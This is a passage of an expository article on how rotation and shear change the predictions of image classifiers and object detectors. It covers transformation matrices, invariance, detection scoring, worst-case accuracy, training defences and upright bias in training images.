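# How rotation and shear change the predictions of image classifiers and object detectors

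## Rotation, shear, invariance and equivariance

Rotation turns a picture in its own plane, as when a photographer holds the camera crooked. Shear slants it, as italic type slants upright letters. A person can still tell what the picture shows, at least when the change is small. A computer vision model takes a grid of pixel values and returns a description of the content, and that description often changes when the picture is rotated or sheared. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers and object detectors.

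An image classifier assigns one class to the whole picture. It computes a score for every class on a fixed list (1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet benchmark), converts the scores into probabilities and predicts the most probable class. An object detector returns a bounding box, a class and a confidence value for each object it finds. The box is normally axis-aligned, with sides parallel to the edges of the picture, so four numbers describe it. Detectors first propose many more boxes than there are objects, sometimes thousands for a single image according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), and a filtering step then deletes the near-duplicates.

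Most image classifiers and object detectors use one of two designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and records where each filter responds, then repeats this on the responses, layer after layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into non-overlapping patches, attaches a position code to each, and combines information across patches. In both designs, most of the network is a backbone that turns pixels into features (numbers that represent edges, textures and parts of objects), and a smaller head turns the features into labels or boxes. A classifier and a detector can have the same backbone and differ only in the head.

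Developers usually train these models with augmentation, which adds altered, correctly labeled copies of the training images. *AutoAugment* (2018), which automatically searches for good combinations of alterations, draws rotations from −30° to 30° and shear factors from −0.3 to 0.3. For a detector, the bounding boxes must change with the image, so *Learning Data Augmentation Strategies for Object Detection* (2019) rotates or shears them too.

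### The two transformations as matrices

Measure positions in pixels from the centre of the picture, with x running to the right and y running upwards. A counter-clockwise rotation by an angle θ and a horizontal shear with factor k move the point (x, y) to a new point (x′, y′) as follows:

$$\text{rotation:}\quad \begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{shear:}\quad \begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & k \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix}$$

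The shear matrix leaves y unchanged and adds k times y to x. Each row of pixels slides sideways in proportion to its distance from the horizontal centre line. For positive k, rows above the line move right and rows below it move left. A vertical shear moves columns up or down in the same way.

Rotating an image by an angle θ about its centre moves a point at distance r from the centre by a straight-line distance of 2r·sin(θ/2). In an image 224 pixels wide and high, a common input size, the corners are about 158 pixels from the centre, so a 10° rotation moves them about 28 pixels. The same rotation moves a point 5 pixels from the centre by less than one pixel. A small rotation therefore causes small displacements only near the centre. A shear that tilts vertical lines by 10° has k = tan 10° ≈ 0.176 and moves the top edge about 20 pixels sideways.

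A clockwise 10° rotation and the shear both move the middle of the top edge about 20 pixels to the right. They differ at the middle of the right-hand edge, which rotation moves 20 pixels down and shear leaves in place. Shear tilts vertical lines but keeps horizontal lines level, so the right angles between them are lost.

This is why shear changes shapes and rotation does not. Every shear stretches the picture in one direction and squeezes it in the direction at right angles to that one, by the factors

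$$\sqrt{1 + k^2/4} + k/2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{1 + k^2/4} - k/2 .$$

For k = 0.3, these factors are about 1.16 and 0.86. A circle 100 pixels across becomes an ellipse about 116 pixels long and 86 wide, with its long axis roughly along a diagonal of the picture. The exact factors multiply to 1, so areas stay the same. Every shear also includes a rotation. With k = 0.3, shearing the picture is the same as stretching and squeezing it by those factors and then rotating it by about 8.5°. A model that fails on sheared pictures may fail because of the rotation, the changed proportions, or both.

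Experiments may report shear in different units. *AutoAugment* specifies shear by the factor k, whereas PyTorch's *affine* function takes an angle in degrees. Since k = tan(angle), a factor of 0.3 is a shear of 16.7°, and a shear of 30° has a factor of 0.58, well outside *AutoAugment*'s range.

### Resampling and the empty corners

The matrices describe points on a continuous plane, but a digital picture has values only at its pixels, and a rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on another one. Software therefore works backwards. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* explains that, for each pixel in the new picture, the image-processing library computes the corresponding point in the old picture and looks up a value there.

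Suppose pixels sit at whole-number coordinates and a program is filling the pixel at (100, 50) after a 10° counter-clockwise rotation. Its source is the point (107.16, 31.88), which falls between four pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest one, (107, 32), which leaves jagged edges. Bilinear interpolation averages all four, with about 73% of the weight on the closest, which blurs fine detail slightly. With either method, the transformed picture differs from the original in more than its geometry.

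Rotating a square image by a multiple of 90° avoids the problem, because every pixel lands exactly on the pixel grid. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) focuses on these rotations because they preserve all of an image's information. Other angles cause trouble even for methods with proven invariance. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) describes a procedure that rotates every image to a standard orientation before classifying it. This is provably invariant to rotation for continuous images, but on real pixels, interpolation and border effects kept the predictions from being fully stable.

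Rotating a square image by 10° inside a frame of the same size leaves the corners of the frame, about 7% of its area, without source pixels and pushes an equal share of the original outside the frame. At 45°, each share is about 17%. A horizontal shear with k = 0.3 leaves thin empty triangles along the left and right edges, totaling 7.5% of the frame.

Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which can be filled or cropped out. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) fills them with black in its main experiments. It also tests filling them with reflected image content, and a "black canvas" version that adds a black margin before rotation so that none of the picture is cut off. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) instead rotates each picture on an enlarged canvas and keeps the largest upright rectangle that contains no empty area.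 This removes the black corners but magnifies the picture when the crop is resized. For example, a 224-pixel square rotated by 10° yields a crop of about 193 pixels, and resizing this to 224 enlarges everything in it by 16%.

Even a clean crop can contain traces of the rotation. Photographs stored as JPEG files contain a faint grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks, which rotates with the photograph. Woehrer found that some networks trained to estimate the angle of rotation had learned to get it from this grid, regardless of what the picture showed. Saving every picture again as a JPEG after the rotation suppressed the shortcut. An experiment on rotation therefore always tests the effects of resampling and border treatment too, and separating these effects requires comparing several treatments.

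### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for a picture, T for a transformation such as a 10° rotation, and f for a model. The model is invariant to T if transforming the picture leaves the output unchanged:

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

It is equivariant if the output changes in step with the picture:

$$f(Tx) = T'f(x)$$

Here T′ is the change in the output that corresponds to T. When T′ leaves the output unchanged, the second equation becomes the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) treated the two this way in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, an early study of convolutional networks.

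A classifier should be invariant, since a photograph of a dog remains one when it hangs crooked. A detector needs invariance for its labels and equivariance for its boxes. Say it puts a box labelled "dog" with its centre 60 pixels to the right of the picture's centre and 40 above it. After a 10° counter-clockwise rotation the label should still be "dog", and the centre of the box should be about 52 pixels to the right and 50 above. If the box stayed where it was, the detector would be perfectly invariant and wrong. (The proper size of the new box is a harder matter, because its sides have to remain parallel to the frame.)

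The same distinction applies inside a network. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) prove in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that if a classifier's backbone is invariant, the whole classifier is too. A classifier can also be invariant without an invariant backbone, because the head can produce the same label even when rotation changes the features. A detector could not use a fully invariant backbone, because the head would have no information about how to move the box when the image rotates.

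Convolutional networks are designed to be equivariant to translation. They apply the same filter at every position, so when a dog shifts to the left, the responses shift with it. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) point out in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* that image borders and the pooling steps that shrink the feature maps can disrupt this. The filters do not rotate with the dog, however, and ordinary vision transformers have no built-in equivariance to rotation either. Some specialised architectures build it in. Other models have to learn invariance from the training data, and augmentation is by far the most common way to achieve this, according to Kvinge and colleagues. Invariance acquired this way is called learned invariance. Schlesinger and colleagues stress that training on rotated copies does not guarantee that the network respects the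 symmetry.

Full invariance to rotation is not always desirable either, because a handwritten 6 turned by 180° is a 9. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) therefore requires the output to stay constant only over a limited set of transformations that would not change a person's answer. In its experiments, these are rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Invariance alone is also of little use, since a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture satisfies the equation. For this reason, most experiments count how many answers are correct after the transformation, rather than how many stay the same.

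### Image, object and viewpoint rotation

"Rotation" covers three different changes in the literature. Picture a mug standing on a table, with its handle to the right.

- Image rotation turns the whole photograph. The mug tilts, and the edge of the table tilts with it by the same angle. Rolling the camera about the direction in which it points has nearly the same effect.
- Object rotation tilts the mug in the picture plane while the table stays level. The rotation matrix now applies only to the mug's pixels, and the relation between the mug and its surroundings changes.
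- Viewpoint rotation turns the mug in three dimensions, for instance about its vertical axis until the handle disappears behind it.

No 2×2 matrix applied to the pixel coordinates can produce that last change, because it brings surfaces into view that the original photograph did not show. A model could handle tilted photographs well and still fail to recognize a mug seen from an unfamiliar side.

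### Scores for classifiers

Accuracy under rotation depends heavily on how the angle is chosen. Random-case accuracy is measured by applying one transformation to each image, drawn at random from the allowed range. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every transformation tried. Engstrom and colleagues try 31 angles, one every 2° from −30° to 30°. When they combine rotations with shifts, they add five positions along each axis, which makes 775 versions of every image.

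Random-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. If a classifier fails on every picture at exactly one of the 31 angles, its random-case accuracy is 30/31, or about 97%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. A classifier that fails at all angles on 3% of the pictures and never on the others scores 97% on both. The gap between the scores therefore indicates whether the failures are concentrated in a few pictures or spread over many. Worst-case accuracy measured on a grid can also be a little too high, since the classifier may fail at an angle between the grid points.

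### Scores for detectors

A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly, so scoring a detector requires a rule for what is close enough. The rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. That passes the usual threshold of 0.5 but fails a stricter one of 0.75.

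Average precision, or AP, combines this rule with the detector's confidence values. Evaluators sort the predicted boxes from most to least confident, then go down the list and compute precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far) at each step. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines AP as the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Each real object can match only one box, so a second box on the same object counts as an error.

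Suppose a picture contains three dogs and the detector returns four boxes:

| Confidence | IoU with the matching dog | Correct at 0.5 | Correct at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | yes | no |
| 0.60 | no match | no | no |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | yes | yes |

At the 0.5 threshold, the first two boxes are correct, so precision is 1 up to a recall of two thirds. The fourth box finds the last dog, so three of the four boxes are correct and precision is 0.75. The AP50 is the area under the precision-recall curve, 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.75, or about 0.92. At the 0.75 threshold, the second box becomes an error and its dog counts as missed, so the AP75 is only 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The labels and confidence values are the same in both calculations, so a detector can lose much of its AP75 under rotation while it still finds every object and labels it correctly.

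Evaluators compute AP for each class and average the results into a single score, sometimes called mAP. AP written without a threshold often means this score averaged again over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

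## Small rotations: random-case and worst-case accuracy of classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues credit the first demonstration that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks to Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*. That earlier work measured how little a picture has to change before the classifier changes its answer. For a classifier f and a picture x, the invariance score is

$$\Delta(x; f) = \min_{T} \frac{d(T)}{\lVert x \rVert} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(Tx) \neq f(x)$$

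where ‖x‖ is the overall magnitude of the pixel values and d(T) is the distance from the original picture to the transformed one. Degrees of rotation and pixels of shift have no common unit, so the method measures distance by the change in the picture itself. Comparing only the first and last pictures would not work, because once an object has moved clear of its old position, moving it further makes no more difference to the pixels. The method instead adds up the pixel changes over many small steps along the shortest route between the two. It explores outward from the untouched picture and stops at the first transformation that changes the label.

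Fawzi and Frossard found that a classifier's invariance can improve much more than its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, adding a third layer to a two-layer convolutional network cut its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but sharply raised its invariance score. Even so, for pictures with an average score or lower, the original and the version that changed the label were hard to tell apart by eye. On MNIST, a set of 28-pixel handwritten digits, augmentation raised the score of a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, by about half. The support vector machine then scored higher than a convolutional network trained without augmentation.

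*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) extended this approach to deeper networks. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because a reader cannot tell from a score of 1.5 how many pictures a classifier will get wrong if the camera is 10° off level.

### Accuracy across a fixed range

In a study released in 2017 and published in 2019, Engstrom and colleagues measured accuracy within a preset range of transformations. They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's width, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets, a common family of deep convolutional networks, for the other two datasets. The ImageNet model was the 50-layer ResNet-50.

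| Accuracy with standard training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random rotation | 95.7% | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Worst rotation | 71.0% | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Worst shift | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst rotation and shift | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, a random rotation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the worst rotation lowers it by 31. The 31 angles tested include 0°, so a picture counts as correct in the worst case only if the network also classifies it correctly when upright. Therefore, about 41% of the pictures that ResNet-50 classifies correctly when upright are misclassified at some tested angle within 30°. This share rises to 59% when the pictures can also be shifted.

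The two rotation scores together also give a rough idea of how often a vulnerable picture fails. ResNet-50 is right at every angle on 45.0% of the ImageNet pictures. For its average to reach 67.9%, it must be right at about 42% of the angles on the remaining 55%. The same calculation gives 67% for CIFAR-10 and 85% for MNIST. A digit that fails at all therefore tends to fail at only a few angles, while the vulnerable ImageNet photographs fail at more than half of them on average. (That last group includes the 24% of photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong even when they are upright.)

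### Where the bad angles lie

Engstrom and colleagues plotted a classifier's results angle by angle for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures and found that errors were scattered across the range rather than occurring only beyond some threshold. The classifier can fail at one angle, be right at a larger one and then fail again. Testing only at the ends of the range therefore misses many failures, as does assuming that a correct prediction at one angle guarantees correct predictions at all smaller angles.

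For most pictures only a small share of the 775 combinations of rotation and shift cause an error, but for a sizeable minority the share is 20% or more. Such pictures are easy to break by accident. If 20% of the allowed transformations fool the network, one random try misses them with probability 0.8 and ten independent tries all miss with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The chance of finding at least one failure in ten tries is

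$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89 .$$

With a share of 5% the chance is 0.40, and with 1% it is about 0.10.

This is why an attack that tries ten random transformations and keeps the worst is so effective. It lowers accuracy to 47.8% on ImageNet, compared with 31.4% for the full grid, and to 20.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.8%. On MNIST it lowers accuracy only to 73.3%, compared with 26.0% for the grid, which would be consistent with fewer combinations fooling the classifier there.

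### Why gradient search misses them

Most research on fooling classifiers concerns pixel noise, meaning tiny changes to individual pixel values that a person can hardly see. The standard way to find harmful noise is gradient search, which repeatedly makes the small change to the input that raises the loss fastest. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. For pixel noise, gradient search reliably finds changes close to the worst case.

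Engstrom and colleagues applied the same gradient search to the angle and the two shifts, taking 200 steps from a random setting. This lowered ImageNet accuracy to 63.1%, compared with 63.4% for a single random transformation. On CIFAR-10 the search was slightly less effective than one random transformation, leaving accuracy at 62.7% rather than 60.9%. On MNIST it was more effective (79.8% against 94.2%), but accuracy was still very far above the true worst case.

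Gradient search can miss the worst-case rotation because the loss, plotted against angle and shift, has many separate peaks, most of them low. The search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. On MNIST, the loss has fewer peaks but wide flat stretches, where there is no slope to follow. A classifier can therefore pass a gradient-based rotation test because the search missed the rotations that fool it.

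A grid avoids the problem but becomes expensive as the number of variables grows. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, proposed a program called GeoRobust that searches the whole range more economically. It splits the range into thirds, tests the model at the centre of each part, then splits again wherever the results so far leave room for a worse case. Large unexplored parts stay in the running even when their centres look harmless, so the search does not get stuck on one peak. (Under a condition on how fast the model's output can change, this also yields guarantees, a subject for the section on shear.)

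In Wang and colleagues' comparison, repeated random tries were enough to find the worst case for rotation alone, but not for rotation combined with shifts and scaling. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 74% to 58% under the worst rotation within 20°, whether the search used GeoRobust, a grid or random tries. With shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10% added, GeoRobust and the grid brought accuracy down to 46%, while random tries reached only 49%.

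Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness of gradient search in a system for landing aircraft. The YOLOv8-Pose network locates the four corners of a runway in a photograph, and a geometric solver works out the aircraft's position from them. Rolling the camera moves the corners in the picture but does not move the aircraft, so the position estimate should not change. The test counted an estimate more than 1,000 metres off as a failure.

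On 100 photographs, with ranges of roll from ±2° to ±30°, gradient search found no more failures than random search. GeoRobust found the most at every range, and within its first ten rounds it ruled out more than 80% of the region that could contain the worst angle. When changes in contrast were added to a roll of up to 10°, the median error produced by gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing per image.

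A flaw in the solver could also have produced this result, since gradient search needs a special version that gradients can pass through. Theau and Ducoffe compared that version with the ordinary one on 1,000 images. The median position errors were identical (2.2%) when both solvers received the true runway corners, and close (6.8% and 5.9%) when they received the network's predictions. The special version was badly wrong on some outliers, so it may have contributed a little, but the many-peaked error remains the likelier explanation. The study covers only one network, which locates points rather than naming objects, but it adds evidence that the difficulty comes from searching over angles and is not peculiar to classifiers.

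### Do cropping and black corners cause the failures?

The failures might come from changes at the edges of the image rather than from the rotation itself. Cropping might remove part of the object, and the ordinary photographs used to train a network rarely have black corners.

To test the first possibility, that lost content causes the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with a margin that prevents any cropping (the "black canvas" test). ResNet-50 got 73.6% of the untouched pictures right, but only 23.8% under the worst rotation and 15.4% under the worst rotation and shift. Both worst-case figures are lower than in the main experiment, where the frame did cut off content. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst rotation was also lower, at 12.4%, about half the earlier figure. Lost content therefore cannot be the main cause. The additional drop may come from the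 margin itself, which forms a visible rectangle around the photograph. This rectangle was always upright during training but tilts when the picture is rotated.

The canvas still leaves large black areas in the picture, so a further test on CIFAR-10 filled them with mirrored image content. Accuracy under a random rotation and shift was 66.4% with mirroring and 60.8% with black, which suggests that black corners account for a few points of the lost accuracy. Mirroring did not help under the worst rotation and shift, where the network scored 5.4% with mirroring and 8.1% with black.

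How the corners are filled matters once a network has trained on rotated pictures. A network trained with black corners scored 59.9% in the worst-case test with black corners but 40.6% with mirrored ones. One trained with mirrored corners scored 54.0% with mirrored corners and 41.5% with black. These networks had partly learned to cope with a particular kind of corner. Alternating between the two fills during training gave 57.0% with black corners and 52.6% with mirrored ones, close to the better result for each fill.

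Mirrored edges are also unnatural, so they could themselves lower accuracy. *Lost in Translation: Modern Image Classifiers still degrade even under simple Translations* (2022) rules this out by using ImageNet pictures in which people have outlined the objects. The search accepts only rotations and shifts that need no padding and keep the whole object in the frame, zooming if necessary. Accuracy still dropped consistently across a large set of classifiers.

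### Training networks to withstand small rotations

Engstrom and colleagues found that training networks on worst-case pixel noise, a method called adversarial training, did not help against rotation. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network scored 21.0% under the worst rotation and the ordinary network scored 24.7%. On MNIST, the two were about equal for rotation alone, but under the worst combination of rotation and shift, the adversarially trained network scored 1.2% and the ordinary one 26.0%. Wang and colleagues tested Inception v3, another convolutional network, under the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling. The version with adversarial training scored 30.6% and the ordinary one 28.2%.

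Training on noise only prepares a network for small changes at each pixel, but turning a picture by a few degrees can replace a white pixel with a black one wherever there is a sharp edge. When Engstrom and colleagues applied noise and rotation together, the loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each alone, another sign that noise and rotation exploit separate weaknesses.

Training on the transformations themselves works better, though how much better depends on the method. The ImageNet results were:

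| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Untouched | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Standard, without random crops | 70.8% | 59.1% | 34.2% | 16.5% |
| Augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 47.3% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 76.1% | 73.2% | 61.1% | 52.8% |

Standard training includes random cropping, which varies the position of objects in the training images. Leaving it out halves accuracy under the worst rotation and shift. It also lowers accuracy under rotation alone by 11 points, even though cropping does not rotate the images.

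Augmentation here meant applying one random rotation and shift from the full range to every training picture. It raised random-case accuracy by 5 points and worst-case accuracy by less than 2, but lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by 10 points. The augmented network was more accurate on transformed pictures (68.6%) than on untouched ones (66.0%), presumably because so few of its training pictures were untouched. Worst-case accuracy rose much more on the simpler datasets, from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. The section on the limits of learned invariance discusses why the gains are so uneven.

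A more recent result suggests that the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures can be smaller. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) reports that augmentation with rotations of up to 30° lowered the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, by about 2 points on seven of nine datasets.

Worst-of-10 training applies ten random transformations to each training picture, runs the network on all ten results and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This concentrates training on transformations that the network handles poorly, whereas much of ordinary augmentation uses ones it already handles well. The method raised ImageNet accuracy under the worst rotation and shift to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on untransformed pictures. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy reached 69.2%. Training takes about six times as long.

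Voting does not change how the network is trained. At test time, the program makes several copies of the image, rotates each by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of the width, classifies them, and returns the most common label. With the standard ImageNet network, this raised accuracy under the worst rotation and shift from 31.4% to 40.2%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by about 3 percentage points.

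Voting helps only if most of the votes are right. The standard CIFAR-10 network handles random transformations poorly, and voting cut its accuracy on untouched pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%. On MNIST, voting lowered the standard network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. One reason may be that a picture already turned by 30° can end up at 45° when the voting procedure rotates it again.

Of the defences in the study, combining worst-of-10 training with voting gave the highest accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, with about 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure was still nearly 20 points below the accuracy on unmodified images.

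### Newer networks

Tests at a single fixed angle show only a small drop in accuracy. Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, rotated every ImageNet picture by 10° and found that this lowered the accuracy of models such as ResNet-152 by a percentage point or more. This is consistent with the large worst-case losses, because different pictures can fail at different angles.

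Wang and colleagues made the broadest worst-case comparison, running GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers. Each image could be rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to 22.4 pixels and scaled by up to 10%, all at once. Some of the results follow. ViT, Swin and BEiT are vision transformers.

| Classifier | Untouched | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% |
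| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 49.4% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| ViT | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| Large ViT | 83.4% | 49.2% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% |

Accuracy on unmodified images is a poor predictor of worst-case accuracy. Swin and ResNet-101 were equally accurate on unmodified images, but their accuracy differed by 20 points under the worst transformation. Even the most robust model, Large BEiT, lost 20 points of accuracy.

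Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness increases with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and that adding layers helps more than widening them. The first claim fits the results best within a family. Large ViT does better than ViT, but ViT does worse than ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters. ResNet-152 scored 53.8%, no better than the shallower ResNet-101 and ResNet-50. The figures are also noisier than they appear in the table. In an earlier experiment in the same study, ResNet-50 scored 46% under the same three transformations, 8 points less than here, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

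More recent work has focused on shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in another paper called *Lost in Translation*, tested whether very large training sets had solved the problem. Their models included OpenCLIP, trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2, which learns features from unlabeled images. They resized each image to 256 pixels, cropped a 224-pixel square and then moved the crop window by a few pixels. This imitates a slight turn of the camera, with new content entering on one side as old content leaves on the other. The shifts add no black edges and require no interpolation, and the object stayed in view in all 1,000 test images.

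DINOv2 kept the same label under every one-pixel shift for 93.5% of the pictures, and under every shift of up to nine pixels for 84.2%. The corresponding figures fell from 85.4% to 65.3% for OpenCLIP and from 86.5% to 69.8% for ResNet-50. These figures count unchanged labels, whether or not they were correct. Random shifts again had a much smaller effect than worst-case shifts. In the nine-pixel test, a random shift left DINOv2's label unchanged 95.9% of the time.

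The features inside the networks were less stable than the labels. For each picture, Shifman and Weiss used the network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. With DINOv2, some one-pixel shift changed which picture was most similar for about 38% of the pictures. The classifier's head removes most of this variation, but it can still affect programs that use the features directly, such as photo library search.

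Their remedy is to score every 140-pixel crop of the picture with a fixed formula and give the network only the highest-scoring crop. If the picture moves by one pixel, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network gets exactly the same pixels as before. With DINOv2, this raised the share of labels that stay the same under every one-pixel shift to 98.8%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The method needs no retraining, but it does not extend to rotation in any obvious way, because a rotated picture no longer contains an identical crop.

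The shift results give little reason to expect a network that fails under tiny shifts to be steady under rotation, but they do not predict how large its weakness to rotation will be. Rotating a 224-pixel image by about 3.3° moves its corners by nine pixels, so displacements of this size are well within the range of small rotations. However, a shift moves everything by the same amount, whereas a rotation barely moves the centre, where the object often is, and tilts whatever it moves.

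*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports a similar worst-case test that shifts images by up to six pixels, with pixels pushed off one side reappearing on the other. Two ordinary transformers lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy, while versions redesigned to avoid aliasing (errors from sampling features too coarsely) lost 2% or less.

No worst-case rotation test of image classifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that studies of defences test networks against a limited range of attacks, and recommends testing them on spatially distorted inputs too. The 2023 results are therefore still the best available guide to how classifiers perform at their worst angle, but they predate the models now in use.

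## Large rotations and the upright bias of training images

Most of the rotations in the previous section stayed within 30° of upright. Larger rotations add another difficulty, because the training images may include no examples of the object at that angle. People usually hold their cameras level and photograph cars on their wheels and horses on their feet, so most training images of a class show it in roughly the same orientation, a pattern called upright bias. A network trained on these images can learn a car's usual orientation as part of what a car looks like.

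If upright bias causes failures, a large rotation should worsen predictions most for classes that nearly always appear the same way up in training images, and least for classes that appear at many angles.

### Which classes survive a quarter turn

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, made this comparison for image rotation. They turned ImageNet photographs by 90°, classified them with GoogLeNet, an early deep convolutional network, and measured the change in accuracy for groups of related classes. A prediction counted as correct if it fell anywhere in the right group, so mistaking one kind of vehicle for another was not an error. Accuracy still fell sharply for most of these groups:

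| Group | Change in group accuracy | Poses in the training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | −55% | mostly one |
| Buildings | −50% | mostly one |
| Hoofed mammals | −45% | mostly one |
| Aquatic birds | −39% | mostly one |
| Invertebrates | −4% | many |

Interpolation and empty corners cannot explain these losses, because the turn was exactly 90°.

Shape and texture matter too. Classifiers still recognised balls and flowers after rotation because they are roughly circular, and zebras and many fruits and vegetables because their texture and colour are distinctive. Invertebrates were also recognised, although they are not circular. They are better evidence for upright bias because Alsallakh and colleagues found that the training images show them at many different angles.

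The study also found units in GoogLeNet that responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, and concluded that these units detect a pose the two groups share. This suggests that the network learned pose as a feature separate from object class.

The groups being compared differ in more than pose. For example, a beetle may have more distinctive texture than a building. The variety of training poses was also judged by eye. A more direct test is to add unusual poses to the training data and see whether the errors go away.

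### Turning objects in three dimensions

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran that test for viewpoint rotation. They rendered computer models of 30 objects against a plain background. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were street items such as traffic lights. Inception v3 classified 83% of the ordinary views correctly. When they gave each object a random orientation, position and distance from the camera, the network was right only 3% of the time for the median object. Rotation explains only part of that loss, because the network also did much worse on objects far from the camera.

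A second experiment rotated each object about one axis at a time. It started from 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly, tried 100 random new angles, and recorded the smallest turn that caused an error. The median of these turns was 8.0° for pitch (tipping the object forwards or backwards), 9.2° for roll (tipping it sideways) and 10.3° for yaw (spinning it about its vertical axis). The closest of 100 random angles is on average about 1.8° from the starting pose, so the search was fine enough to measure turns of this size.

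These figures come from random starting poses that the network happened to get right, so they don't measure a classifier's tolerance when it starts from an upright object. The network's correct answers were confined to small regions of the range of poses, so many starting points were probably already close to an error. Objects in their usual pose seem to be safer. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies of 91% to 100% for five newer networks on objects within 10° of their usual pose.

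Alcorn and colleagues then added unusual poses of their 30 objects to the training data of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network therefore learned unusual poses mostly for the particular objects it had trained on. Each class had only one such object, so training on many different school buses or traffic lights might give better results.

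### Picture, object or viewpoint

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, compared all three kinds of rotation on 38 classifiers. Their main test used viewpoint rotation. They placed computer models of 17 objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, on two suitable backgrounds and a plain grey one. They then turned each object through a full circle about each of three axes, in steps of 2°. They kept only objects that ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time when within 10° of upright, so poor rendering is unlikely to explain the failures in other poses.

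Accuracy was on average 29.5% lower in the unusual poses than near upright. The best network lost 14.5% and the worst 45.5%.

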